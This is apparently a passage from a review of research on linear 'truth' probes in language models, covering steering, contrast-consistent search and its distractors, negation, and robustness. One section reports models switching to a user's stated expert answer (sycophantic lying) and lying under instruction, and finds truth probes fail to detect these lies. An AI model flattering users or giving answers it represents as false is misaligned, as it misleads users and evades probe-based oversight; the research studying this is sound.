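To decide where to place their probes, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true, and copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time. Copying pushed the answer towards TRUE at the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt. The activations at the end of the prompt already encode the model's answer, so Marks and Tegmark put their probes at the end of the statement, where the model could have combined the city and the country but had not yet reached the request for a label.

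This is also where they made the shifts described earlier. They scaled each direction so that adding it would turn the average false statement in the probe's training set into the average true one. Let D be the average probability of the answer TRUE minus that of FALSE. The effect of the shift on false statements is

(D after the shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

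If D were −0.6 for false statements, 0.6 for true ones, and 0.42 for false ones after the shift, the effect would be 1.02 / 1.2, or 0.85. The table gives the results on Spanish statements for the difference-of-means directions.

| Direction trained on | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| cities, with and without "not" | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
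| "larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

So a direction learned from sentences about cities or numbers can change how the model labels sentences about Spanish vocabulary, which is good evidence that the model uses something along these directions. But the directions that classify best don't always have the most effect on the model's labels. In the 13B model, adding "smaller than" sentences to the probe's training data made the probe more accurate on Spanish statements but greatly weakened its direction's effect.

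The bottom row makes it hard to say what the model is using. Among the plain Spanish statements, truth has a correlation of 0.95 with the 70B model's probability estimate, so a shift towards "probable" and a shift towards "true" should have similar effects. In the 70B model, their effects differ only when making true statements look false, where the likely-text direction is much weaker. Repeating the experiment on Spanish statements with "not" would better distinguish truth from probability, because the probable ending of those statements is usually false. The experiment also prompts the model for a verdict of TRUE or FALSE, so these results don't show that the model uses the same direction when it uses a statement as a premise or selects what to write next.

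### Steering what a model writes

Li and colleagues did test free writing. They chose the 48 attention heads whose probes were most accurate on TruthfulQA. As the model generated each token of an answer, they added α·σ·θ to the output of each chosen head, where θ is the head's truth direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and α sets the strength. They scored the answers by multiplying the share that were true by the share that were informative, because a model could otherwise score well by always replying "I have no comment".

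Without intervention, LLaMA-7B scored 30.5%. A random direction raised this only to 31.2%, so disturbing the model is not enough to make it more truthful. The logistic regression direction raised the score to 34.8%, and the difference of means raised it to 42.3%. CCS raised it to 33.4%, though features other than truth can also pass its consistency test. The effect was larger in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, where the score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%.

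These gains do not necessarily come from a truth feature. Because TruthfulQA's answers differ in style, pushing the model towards hedging or opening with "No" could also raise the score. Li and colleagues tested their method on three other benchmarks without retuning it, and LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose on all of them: from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. The direction therefore seems slightly useful beyond TruthfulQA. When both methods could use only 5% of TruthfulQA's questions, prompting with worked examples scored 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for the intervention.

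### Later checks

Tiwari and colleagues tested which parts of a truth direction affect a model's answers. They told Google's Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions incorrectly, then used a sparse autoencoder to break its activations down into a sum of simpler features. They ranked these features by how closely they align with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between True and False is to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing features that ranked highly in both changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. The gap was narrower on a held-out half of the data, at 12.2% against 8.5%.

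Nearly all the changes were from True to False. In one test on 800 statements, 86 answers switched in that direction and only 4 switched the other way, and the model became no more accurate. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the loss of evidence for "True". But they took the activations from the end of the prompt, where Marks and Tegmark had found the model's answer already encoded, so the features may have more to do with producing the word "True" than with whether the statement is true.

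Some attempts to steer with an accurate probe have failed. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe on Minerva-7B detected falsehood with 77% accuracy, but removing its direction restored the true answer in none of 25 prompts. Removing a direction tied to the specific false word restored it in 11. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe was 100% accurate, yet pushing activations along its direction had no consistent effect. This is weaker evidence because the pushes were small in the main test. Even when an intervention fails, the model may still use the information, since a second copy might be stored elsewhere. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that directions specific to one domain steer better than general ones.

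The best of these probes have therefore found a real signal. It holds up on new statements, wording cannot explain how well it transfers, and in some models changing it changes the answers. But a feature that merely correlates with truth on the tested statements would produce the same results if the model used it when answering. Showing that the signal represents truth requires experiments that separate truth from the features that usually correlate with it.

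## What do the distractor experiments show?

In a distractor experiment, researchers add a feature unrelated to truth to a set of questions, then check whether a probe picks up that feature or truth. The best-known experiments of this kind tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Burns and colleagues designed CCS for questions where human labels would be unreliable or unavailable.

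### How CCS works

Burns and colleagues start by writing each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer, so "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts, x+ and x−, form a contrast pair, and exactly one of them is correct. They run the language model on both and record its activations at the last token.

The two texts differ most obviously in their last word, "Yes" or "No". To stop a probe from detecting just that word, Burns and colleagues normalise the activations. They average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each one, then do the same for the "No" texts. Both groups then have an average of zero, so the last word alone no longer separates them.

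The probe has the same form as a supervised one, a weighted sum passed through a sigmoid, and it gives each text a score p between 0 and 1. Training looks for weights that minimise the sum of two penalties, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x+), p(x−)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by giving every text 0.5, so the confidence loss penalises pairs in which neither score is close to 0.

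| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, the probe averages p(x+) and 1 − p(x−) and compares the result with 0.5. The loss does not determine which side of 0.5 means "yes", so Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the higher accuracy.

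On ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions, CCS was 71.2% accurate on average across five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Misleading context also affected CCS less. When prompts for a model called UnifiedQA began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Directions learned from one dataset usually worked on the others too.

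Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that CCS approximately finds a model's representation of truth. Their reasoning depends on the premise that logical consistency is a property "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy".

### Why the logic does not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss cannot tell truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Choose any such property, and let h be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for questions that don't. Now take the probe with p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h. Substituting these into the two losses gives

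consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

Suppose h is 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't. The probe's final score for the question is ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h, so its answers depend only on whether the question mentions an animal. The loss is as low as it can be.

| Question | h | p(x+) | p(x−) | Loss | Probe's answer | Correct answer |
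|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Are cats fish? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| Is Paris in France? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| Is Paris in Japan? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | no |

This probe is right half the time, but its answers are always consistent in the sense that CCS measures. A probe meets that standard if it accepts one answer to each question and rejects the other, whatever rule it uses to choose between them.

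The second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any yes-or-no property, there is another probe with exactly the same loss whose answers follow that property. The new probe changes both scores from p to 1 − p on every question where the original probe's answer disagrees with the property. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Both pairs have sums that are 0.1 away from 1, and the new scores are just as close to 0 or 1 as the old ones. The proof uses a corrected confidence loss that treats scores near 0 and near 1 alike, because the original loss favoured scores near 0.

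The theorems show only that these probes exist as mathematical functions, not that a linear probe could compute those functions from a real model's activations or that training would find them. CCS could still find truth in practice if truth were the most prominent feature that fits its objective. Burns has also argued that models contain few truth-like features, which the theorems neither prove nor disprove.

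### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in three models: Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with two standard methods that also need no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, and k-means here divides the points into two clusters. They applied both to the difference between the activations of the two texts in each pair, and ran every method from 50 random starting points.

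In the first experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Without a distractor, CCS, PCA and k-means all did well on Chinchilla. Farquhar and colleagues then added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%, which is chance. PCA, k-means and many of the 50 CCS probes instead sorted the prompts by their last word, with 100% accuracy.

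Both texts in a CCS pair end with the same word, so a probe that simply detected "Banana" would give both a score of 1, for a consistency loss of 1. To get a low loss, the probe has to detect a combination, scoring 1 for "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and 0 for the other two cases. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that a linear probe can detect this combination if the model encodes it along its own direction, and they cite evidence that models do encode such combinations. Normalisation does not remove the combination, because it is present in half of the "positive" texts and half of the "negative" ones. The correct answer is also a combination, of "positive" with a favourable review or "negative" with an unfavourable one, so a method that removed every combination would remove truth as well.

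The second experiment used a more natural distractor. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and after each review it gave her opinion, which was randomly positive or negative. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. This happened after one statement of her opinion in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but a similar pattern appeared in the instruction-tuned model only after about five.

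Farquhar and colleagues point out that the prompt contains "positive" or "negative" twice, once in Alice's opinion and once in the answer, and that the feature may only register whether the two words match. The result therefore does not show that the probes read a representation of what Alice believes. A word-matching feature would still be a distractor, but it would not support the idea that probes can pick up a simulated speaker's beliefs instead of the model's own knowledge.

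In the third experiment, Alice's opinion was implicit. The task was to choose the topic of a short text, and the prompt included examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, answered wrongly whenever the text was about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla matched Alice's wrong answers on texts about companies but did well on other topics. PCA and k-means stayed accurate. The effect did not appear in the instruction-tuned model, and T5-11B did too poorly on the ordinary version of the task for a clear comparison.

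### Prompts and prominence

The fourth experiment added no distractor. Farquhar and colleagues used three prompts to ask Chinchilla whether answers to TruthfulQA questions were true. The first was plain, the second asked the reader to take questions literally and avoid common myths, and the third gave the same instructions to a "Professor Smith". The last two prompts improved accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means, although the facts had not changed. The other two models showed less systematic differences between prompts.

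Laurito and colleagues repeated this test on Mistral-7B. Their results on TruthfulQA varied too much to interpret, but on another set of claims, PCA's accuracy rose from 66% with the plain prompt to 79% with either of the others, and CCS's rose from 66% to 73% and 76%. A supervised linear probe was 81% accurate with all three prompts, so the prompt seems to have changed how prominent the correct answers were, rather than how well a linear probe could recover them.

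Finally, Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers from CCS and PCA. Two independent methods that are each 70% accurate would agree on 58% of questions, with both right on 49% and both wrong on 9%. In every case, CCS and PCA agreed more often than independence would predict. That could happen if both found truth and failed on the same hard questions, so the agreement does not show which feature they found. It does suggest that the consistency loss contributes little, since PCA does not use it. Burns and colleagues' own results support this, with accuracies of 70.1% for PCA and 71.2% for CCS.

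Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested this by training probes on LLaMA-2-7B with one loss at a time. On statements about cities, the full CCS method was 99% accurate. The confidence loss alone gave 98% and the consistency loss alone gave 70%, so most of the accuracy on these statements can be achieved with the confidence loss. Schouten and Bloem found that this loss favours prominent features. It pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, because large activations produce scores near 0 and 1.

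Schouten and Bloem also found a distractor that nobody had planted in COPA, a dataset of questions about causes and effects. One question asks whether "I confronted him" or "I smiled at him" is the more likely result of a man cutting in line. CCS averaged only 59% accuracy on this dataset. They then used a related method that ranks directions by how strongly they contrast the two texts in each pair. The top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS probe.

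### Attempts to remove the distractors

Laurito and colleagues proposed cluster normalisation as a remedy. They average the activations of the two texts in each pair, which keeps what the texts share, such as ending in "Banana". They then use an algorithm to group pairs with similar averages, and normalise each group separately. Within a group of "Banana" pairs, the combination that misled CCS is always present in the "positive" texts and always absent from the "negative" ones, so subtracting the group's average for each type of text removes it. The difference between true and false texts remains because the group contains both favourable and unfavourable reviews, so the "positive" text is true in some pairs and false in others.

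The table gives accuracy on the reviews for Mistral-7B.

| Method | Random words added | Alice's opinion added |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| PCA | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| PCA with cluster normalisation | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Supervised probe | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Cluster normalisation helped CCS in both cases, but it made almost no difference to PCA when the distractor was Alice's opinion. It also did not reduce the effect of the professor prompt. If a group contained only questions with the same correct answer, subtracting the averages would remove the information about truth too.

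Laurito and colleagues also found weaker distractor effects than Farquhar and colleagues. Only a few CCS probes on Mistral-7B followed Alice's stated opinion, and none followed her implicit opinion about companies. Laurito and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may not represent the implicit opinion as prominently as Chinchilla does.

Later tests were less encouraging. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong. When the prompt mentioned a professor's answer, which matched one of the two at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve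 accuracy when the prompt included the professor's answer.

The same researchers asked whether statements by politicians and commentators were factually correct. Almost every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead, and the only exceptions were ensembles of many PCA directions. Labels from an easier task did not solve the problem either. A probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" statements became less accurate on the maths problems when the professor's answer was present.

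More elaborate consistency checks still depend on prominence. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. In a test on pairs of poems, the "better" poem was secretly the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing made that preference prominent to the model.

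*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) tested CCS on harmful statements and safe counterparts in 16 models. In some pairs, the two statements differed only by "not". Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" worsened the results for models that had separated the pairs well, which suggests that the probes had responded to the meaning of "not". But many of the harmful statements are both false and offensive, so a probe could separate them from the safe ones without tracking truth.

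### Was the truth feature still there?

Farquhar and colleagues report that supervised probes worked well in all their experiments, but they tested the probes on the training data, where a probe with thousands of weights can succeed whatever the labels are. Laurito and colleagues provide better evidence because they set aside 30% of their data for testing. Their supervised probes were 94% accurate with random words and 85% accurate with Alice's opinion, so the activations still contained the correct answers.

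Plots of Chinchilla's activations support this. The prompts formed two large groups according to the last word or Alice's opinion, and each group split into smaller ones according to the sentiment of the review. The activations still encoded the correct answer, but less prominently than the distractor.

In one case, label-free probes recovered correct answers that the model did not give. When the prompt included the anti-capitalist Alice, Mistral-7B's own accuracy on texts about companies fell from 96% to 39%, as one would expect if it were predicting what Alice would say. PCA was still 100% accurate on those texts, and most CCS probes were also highly accurate.

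The distractor experiments show that a feature can obey the logic of truth without being a truth feature, but they do not show that models lack one. Labels could separate the distractors from truth here because the researchers assigned the distractors at random, so "Banana" went with a positive review only about half the time. Labels cannot rule out a distractor that agrees with them, and what experts accept as true agrees with almost every label anyone can supply.

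## Does one feature cover everything people call true?

Anyone who knows that Paris is in France can tell that "Paris is not in France" is false, and can use the same concept of truth to judge a sum or a claim about the plot of a novel. If models share this concept, one feature should separate true from false statements in all these cases, as Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition requires. Early probes, however, failed on statements containing "not".

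### Why early probes failed on negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers on LLaMA-30B, a 60-layer model. They trained the classifiers on affirmative statements (ones without "not") about several topics. They then tested the classifiers on scientific facts (a topic left out of training) and on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the accuracies.

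| Layer | Facts | Facts with "not" | Facts with "not", after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 56 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 60 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative facts themselves and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. The classifiers still did only slightly better than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifiers had probably learned some other property that correlates with truth in the training data.

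But classifiers that had learned nothing relevant to negated statements would have been right about half the time. These did worse than that before the extra training, so something was pushing their answers the wrong way. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation. They approximate the activations h of a statement as

h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and μ is the average for statements of the same topic and kind. The vector t_G is a general truth direction that points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The vector t_P also points towards the true statements when they are affirmative, but if they contain "not", it points towards the false ones instead.

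A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot separate these two vectors, so its direction is t_G + t_P. The table shows the scores such a probe would give four statements, measured from μ, if the vectors were at right angles and had lengths of 1 and 2.

| Statement | True? | Sign of t_G | Sign of t_P | Score if t_P is longer | Score if t_G is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
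| Paris is in France. | yes | + | + | 5 | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan. | no | − | − | −5 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | yes | + | − | −3 | 3 |
| Paris is not in France. | no | − | + | 3 | −3 |

The probe is right about affirmative statements either way. Its score for a negated statement is

τ(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²),

which has the correct sign if t_G is longer and the wrong sign if t_P is longer. If they are equally long, the score is zero and the probe can only guess.

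The sign of t_P is positive whenever the sentence names the country Paris is in, whether or not it contains "not". This vector may therefore encode whether the city and the country belong together, the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark suggested as an alternative to truth. It could also represent the affirmative claim as true or false, before the model adjusts for "not".

The equation also shows why a few negated examples do not help much. If a share f of the training statements contain "not", and each kind is half true and half false, the difference of means points along t_G + (1 − 2f)t_P. The unwanted t_P term disappears only when f is one half. Levinstein and Herrmann's 550 negated statements were about 3% of their training data, which would leave 93% of t_P in place. Their classifiers were not linear, so this figure is only a rough guide.

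Bürger and colleagues tested their account on layer 12 of the chat version of Llama-3-8B, using affirmative and negated statements about six topics. They estimated the two vectors from five topics and used them to classify statements about the sixth. The general direction was accurate on both kinds of statement, while t_P was accurate on affirmative statements but wrong about almost every negated one. Logistic regression trained on equal numbers of both kinds was 94.5% accurate on topics left out of training. They also found the same structure in Gemma-7B and LLaMA-2-13B.

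The general direction was less successful on statements joined by "and" or "or", where the best method Bürger and colleagues tried was 75.1% accurate. They could still separate true from false statements about cities after removing both vectors from the activations, so the model also encodes features that correlate with truth only within one topic.

### Is the problem in the probe or the model?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the probes' failure on negation to the model. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated versions of the same statements. In Llama-2-7B, the probes did not beat chance on any of six topics. They beat it on four topics in Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the 70B chat model. Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as beating chance, which is a low bar, but the trend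 suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently. As a control, Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes were not creating the separation between true and false statements themselves.

A model may still encode whether negated statements are true when a probe trained on affirmative statements fails on them. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new non-linear probes on negated statements in Llama-3.1-8B and found that they worked about as well as probes for affirmative ones. In the equation, true and false negated statements differ by 2(t_G − t_P), which a new probe can detect unless the two vectors are the same. Whether the old probe transfers depends on which vector is longer, and that can vary between models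 and layers.

Poulis and colleagues measured the change between layers in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation in activations related to truth, and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had looked, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, t_P's share was falling and t_G explained more. This would explain why their probes for plain city statements classified negated ones backwards in early layers but not in the middle ones.

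The two-dimensional structure therefore seems to be a stage in processing. The model may first look up whether Paris and France go together and apply "not" later. This intermediate step is not evidence against a shared concept of truth if a later step corrects it. But this order of processing does not explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they tested the last layers of their model, LLaMA-30B. That model is older, and perhaps its general direction never became dominant.

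### Counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues also tested whether a truth direction still works when the model has to calculate. Probes almost perfectly classified statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." When the list had five cities, a probe trained on five-city lists reached an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on two-city lists reached 0.57. Most of the decline came with the third city. The model then has to count, whereas it can check two cities as it would in a sentence with "and".

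Probes trained on arithmetic gave the most impressive transfer and also some of the weakest. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 across plain statements about cities, ones with "not" and ones with "and". The average rose to 1.0 when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. One-step sums and geography have no obvious narrow property in common that could explain this. However, probes trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13".

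These failures may have little to do with the concept of truth. The models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters and had to process each statement without writing out any steps. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer the corresponding questions. Someone who glances at a three-step sum may not know whether it is correct, but still has the concept of truth. The five-city result is harder to explain this way, because the activations held some information about the answer that the two-city probe missed. Still, the new probe might have relied on a cue that exists only in counting sentences.

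The prompt also affects the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple city statements, the new direction was almost at right angles to the original in many layers. When they left out "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the original. The activations at the end of a prompt with "Answer:" already encode the answer the model is about to give, so the new direction may represent that answer, while the original may represent something about the statement.

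### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* is the broadest test of whether one direction is enough. It covers five kinds of truth.

| Kind | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. |
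| Ethical | "This is wrong", said of an action most people condemn. |

The ethical set has 4,000 examples and each of the others has about 1,200, half of them true. Some false statements add "not", while others change a number or replace a name, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting one kind of alteration. The researchers trained logistic regression probes on layer 33 of the chat model Llama-3.3-70B, using activations averaged over all the tokens in the model's reply. Each probe was nearly perfect on its own kind of truth and also worked well on the other four.

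The study also tested the probes on lies, including sycophantic ones. The researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics, then asked them again with an introduction in which the user claimed to be an expert, such as a physics professor at Stanford, and stated an answer. The model switched to the user's answer in 8.5% of cases, and the researchers labelled these replies as lies. They compared these with replies to the same questions and introductions, but with the user stating the model's original answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth separated the two sets of replies with an AUROC of about 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

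Calling these replies lies assumes that the model still represents its first answer as true. If the model treated the professor's opinion as evidence, it might have changed its verdict along with its reply, and a truth probe should then not flag the new reply. The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the test with only the questions that the model had first answered correctly, and they got the same result. The new answers to these questions are false, but the model may not represent them as false. Some of the questions also require calculation, which may weaken the probes.

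In the second kind, called expectation-inverted lying, the user tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the reply is a true or false statement. Because the user expects falsehoods, the researchers count the true statements as lies. A probe that followed literal truth would therefore have an AUROC near 0, and one that followed the user's expectations would have an AUROC near 1. The probes' AUROC was again about 0.55, so they did neither reliably. A probe trained on these examples had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it tended to score them backwards. These results show that a truth direction is not a general lie detector. They are weaker evidence that the model has several concepts of truth, because the labels do not follow truth and the pretence itself may change what the model represents.

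Post-training appears to contribute to the failure on sycophancy. The researchers trained probes on every kind of truth except ethical and tested them on sycophantic lies. AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both Llama-8B and Llama-70B, but 0.59 and 0.62 for the chat versions. The difference also appeared in Qwen models, but only with a heavier penalty on large probe weights. The researchers suggest this change could help explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do, but did not test whether it causes the flattery.

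### What joint training recovers

A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, including both kinds of lie. The researchers take this as proof that a general truth direction exists and that narrower training data had failed to isolate it. However, a single probe can succeed on every domain without any general feature. Suppose one activation is 1 for true facts, −1 for false facts, and 0 for replies to a user who has stated an opinion. Suppose another is 1 for honest replies to such a user, −1 for sycophantic ones, and 0 for plain facts. A probe that adds the two will classify both the facts and the replies correctly, although each activation covers only one of them.

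The researchers recognise that a probe may be relying on a mixture of narrow features. One way to test this is to leave a whole domain out of training. They cite a 2024 study in which Junteng Liu and colleagues found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well between tasks. A mixture of narrow features should fail on a task that uses none of them, so this result supports a broader feature, at least for tasks similar to those in the training datasets.

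Another possible test is to compare the directions themselves, but the angle between them can mislead. The directions for definitional and empirical truth are nearly at right angles, yet the definitional probe has an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 activations per token at each layer, but these vary mostly along fewer than 100 directions. Weights along the other directions change the angle while hardly affecting the scores. The researchers therefore compare probe directions a and b using

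a·Σb / √((a·Σa)(b·Σb)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. It accounts for 98% of the variation in how well probes transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. The high figure is not surprising, because a probe whose scores closely match those of a nearly perfect probe must also classify well. But it does mean that directions at right angles, such as those Poulis and colleagues found with different prompts, are not enough to show that a model has separate notions of truth.

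The study has better evidence for narrow features. The researchers removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on one domain at a time. These probes worked well on their own domain but were close to chance on most others. In another test, they erased everything a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth, then retrained probes for the remaining kinds. Each new probe still classified its own kind perfectly, but transferred to only some of the others. A mathematical model fitted to these results gave most weight to directions shared by three to six domains, including one for ethical, definitional and logical truth. The researchers conclude that truth directions range from general to specific, with many in between.

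### Steering with general and specific directions

To find out which directions affect the model's answers, the researchers changed the activations of Llama-8B as it processed 1,024 factual questions. Each question came with its correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

Directions specific to one domain raised the log ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes correspond to a rise of about 5% and a fall of about 7% in the ratio itself. The changes in the log ratio were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11, where the model already gave the correct answer a much higher probability, and minimal where it gave the wrong answer a higher one. The general direction made both answers more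 probable, but it raised the probability of the wrong one more.

One explanation is that the model uses only the specific directions and that the general direction is just their sum. But the test favoured the specific directions, because most of them came from factual statements and the test questions were also factual. The general direction also had to cover sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. A fairer test would steer the model on several kinds of question, including ones where a user has stated an opinion.

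Marks and Tegmark steered a model's responses to Spanish statements using a direction from city statements, which also counts against the idea that only narrow directions have an effect. But they measured TRUE and FALSE labels, whereas this study measured the model's preference between two answers. A general feature could matter more when the model judges a statement than when it recalls a name.

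### Statements that are neither true nor false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to classifying every statement as true or false. They wrote statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and labelled them "neither" because a model could not have learned anything about them. They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words.

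Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let ordinary probes, trained only on true and false statements, abstain when a score did not clearly fit one class. The probes still often confidently labelled invented statements as true or false. Results were better with a new method that trains three linear classifiers, one for each label, and uses evidence from every token instead of only the last. Its success shows that the models encode some difference between invented statements and ordinary ones.

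Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also report that the directions for "true" and "false" are not exact opposites, which they take as evidence that models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. But the third class could produce this result on its own. Suppose true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1). The direction from the average of the other two classes to "true" is (1.5, −0.5), and the direction to "false", computed the same way, is (−1.5, −0.5). The cosine of the angle between them is −0.8, where exact opposites would give −1, even though truth and falsehood are symmetrical in this example.

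It is also unclear whether the third signal is about truth. It could mark unfamiliar names. Even if it marks a model's lack of knowledge about a statement, that doesn't mean the statement lacks a truth value, as the example of the number of stars showed. A three-way signal for "accept", "reject" and "no information" would be useful for representing belief, and a truth probe that ignored it would give misleading results, but the signal would not show that the model's concept of truth has three values.

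### Does the feature depend on familiar wording?

People can judge whether a claim is true however it is phrased, provided they understand it. Haller and colleagues tested whether this holds for ten language models by adding typos or stray punctuation to statements, translating them into French and Spanish, or rearranging them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda. They trained new probes on each altered set, so the test did not depend on probes transferring from ordinary sentences. They also measured the probability each model assigned to the text, as a sign of how similar the text was to its training data.

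On simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the text became less probable. The same pattern appeared in other models and on harder datasets. The exception was translation, which lowered AUROC sharply without making the text noticeably less probable. Larger models were not always more robust. With the non-linear probe, Llama-3.1-70B had the steepest decline and Gemma-3-4B the shallowest. Haller and colleagues conclude that these truth representations depend on superficial resemblance to training data.

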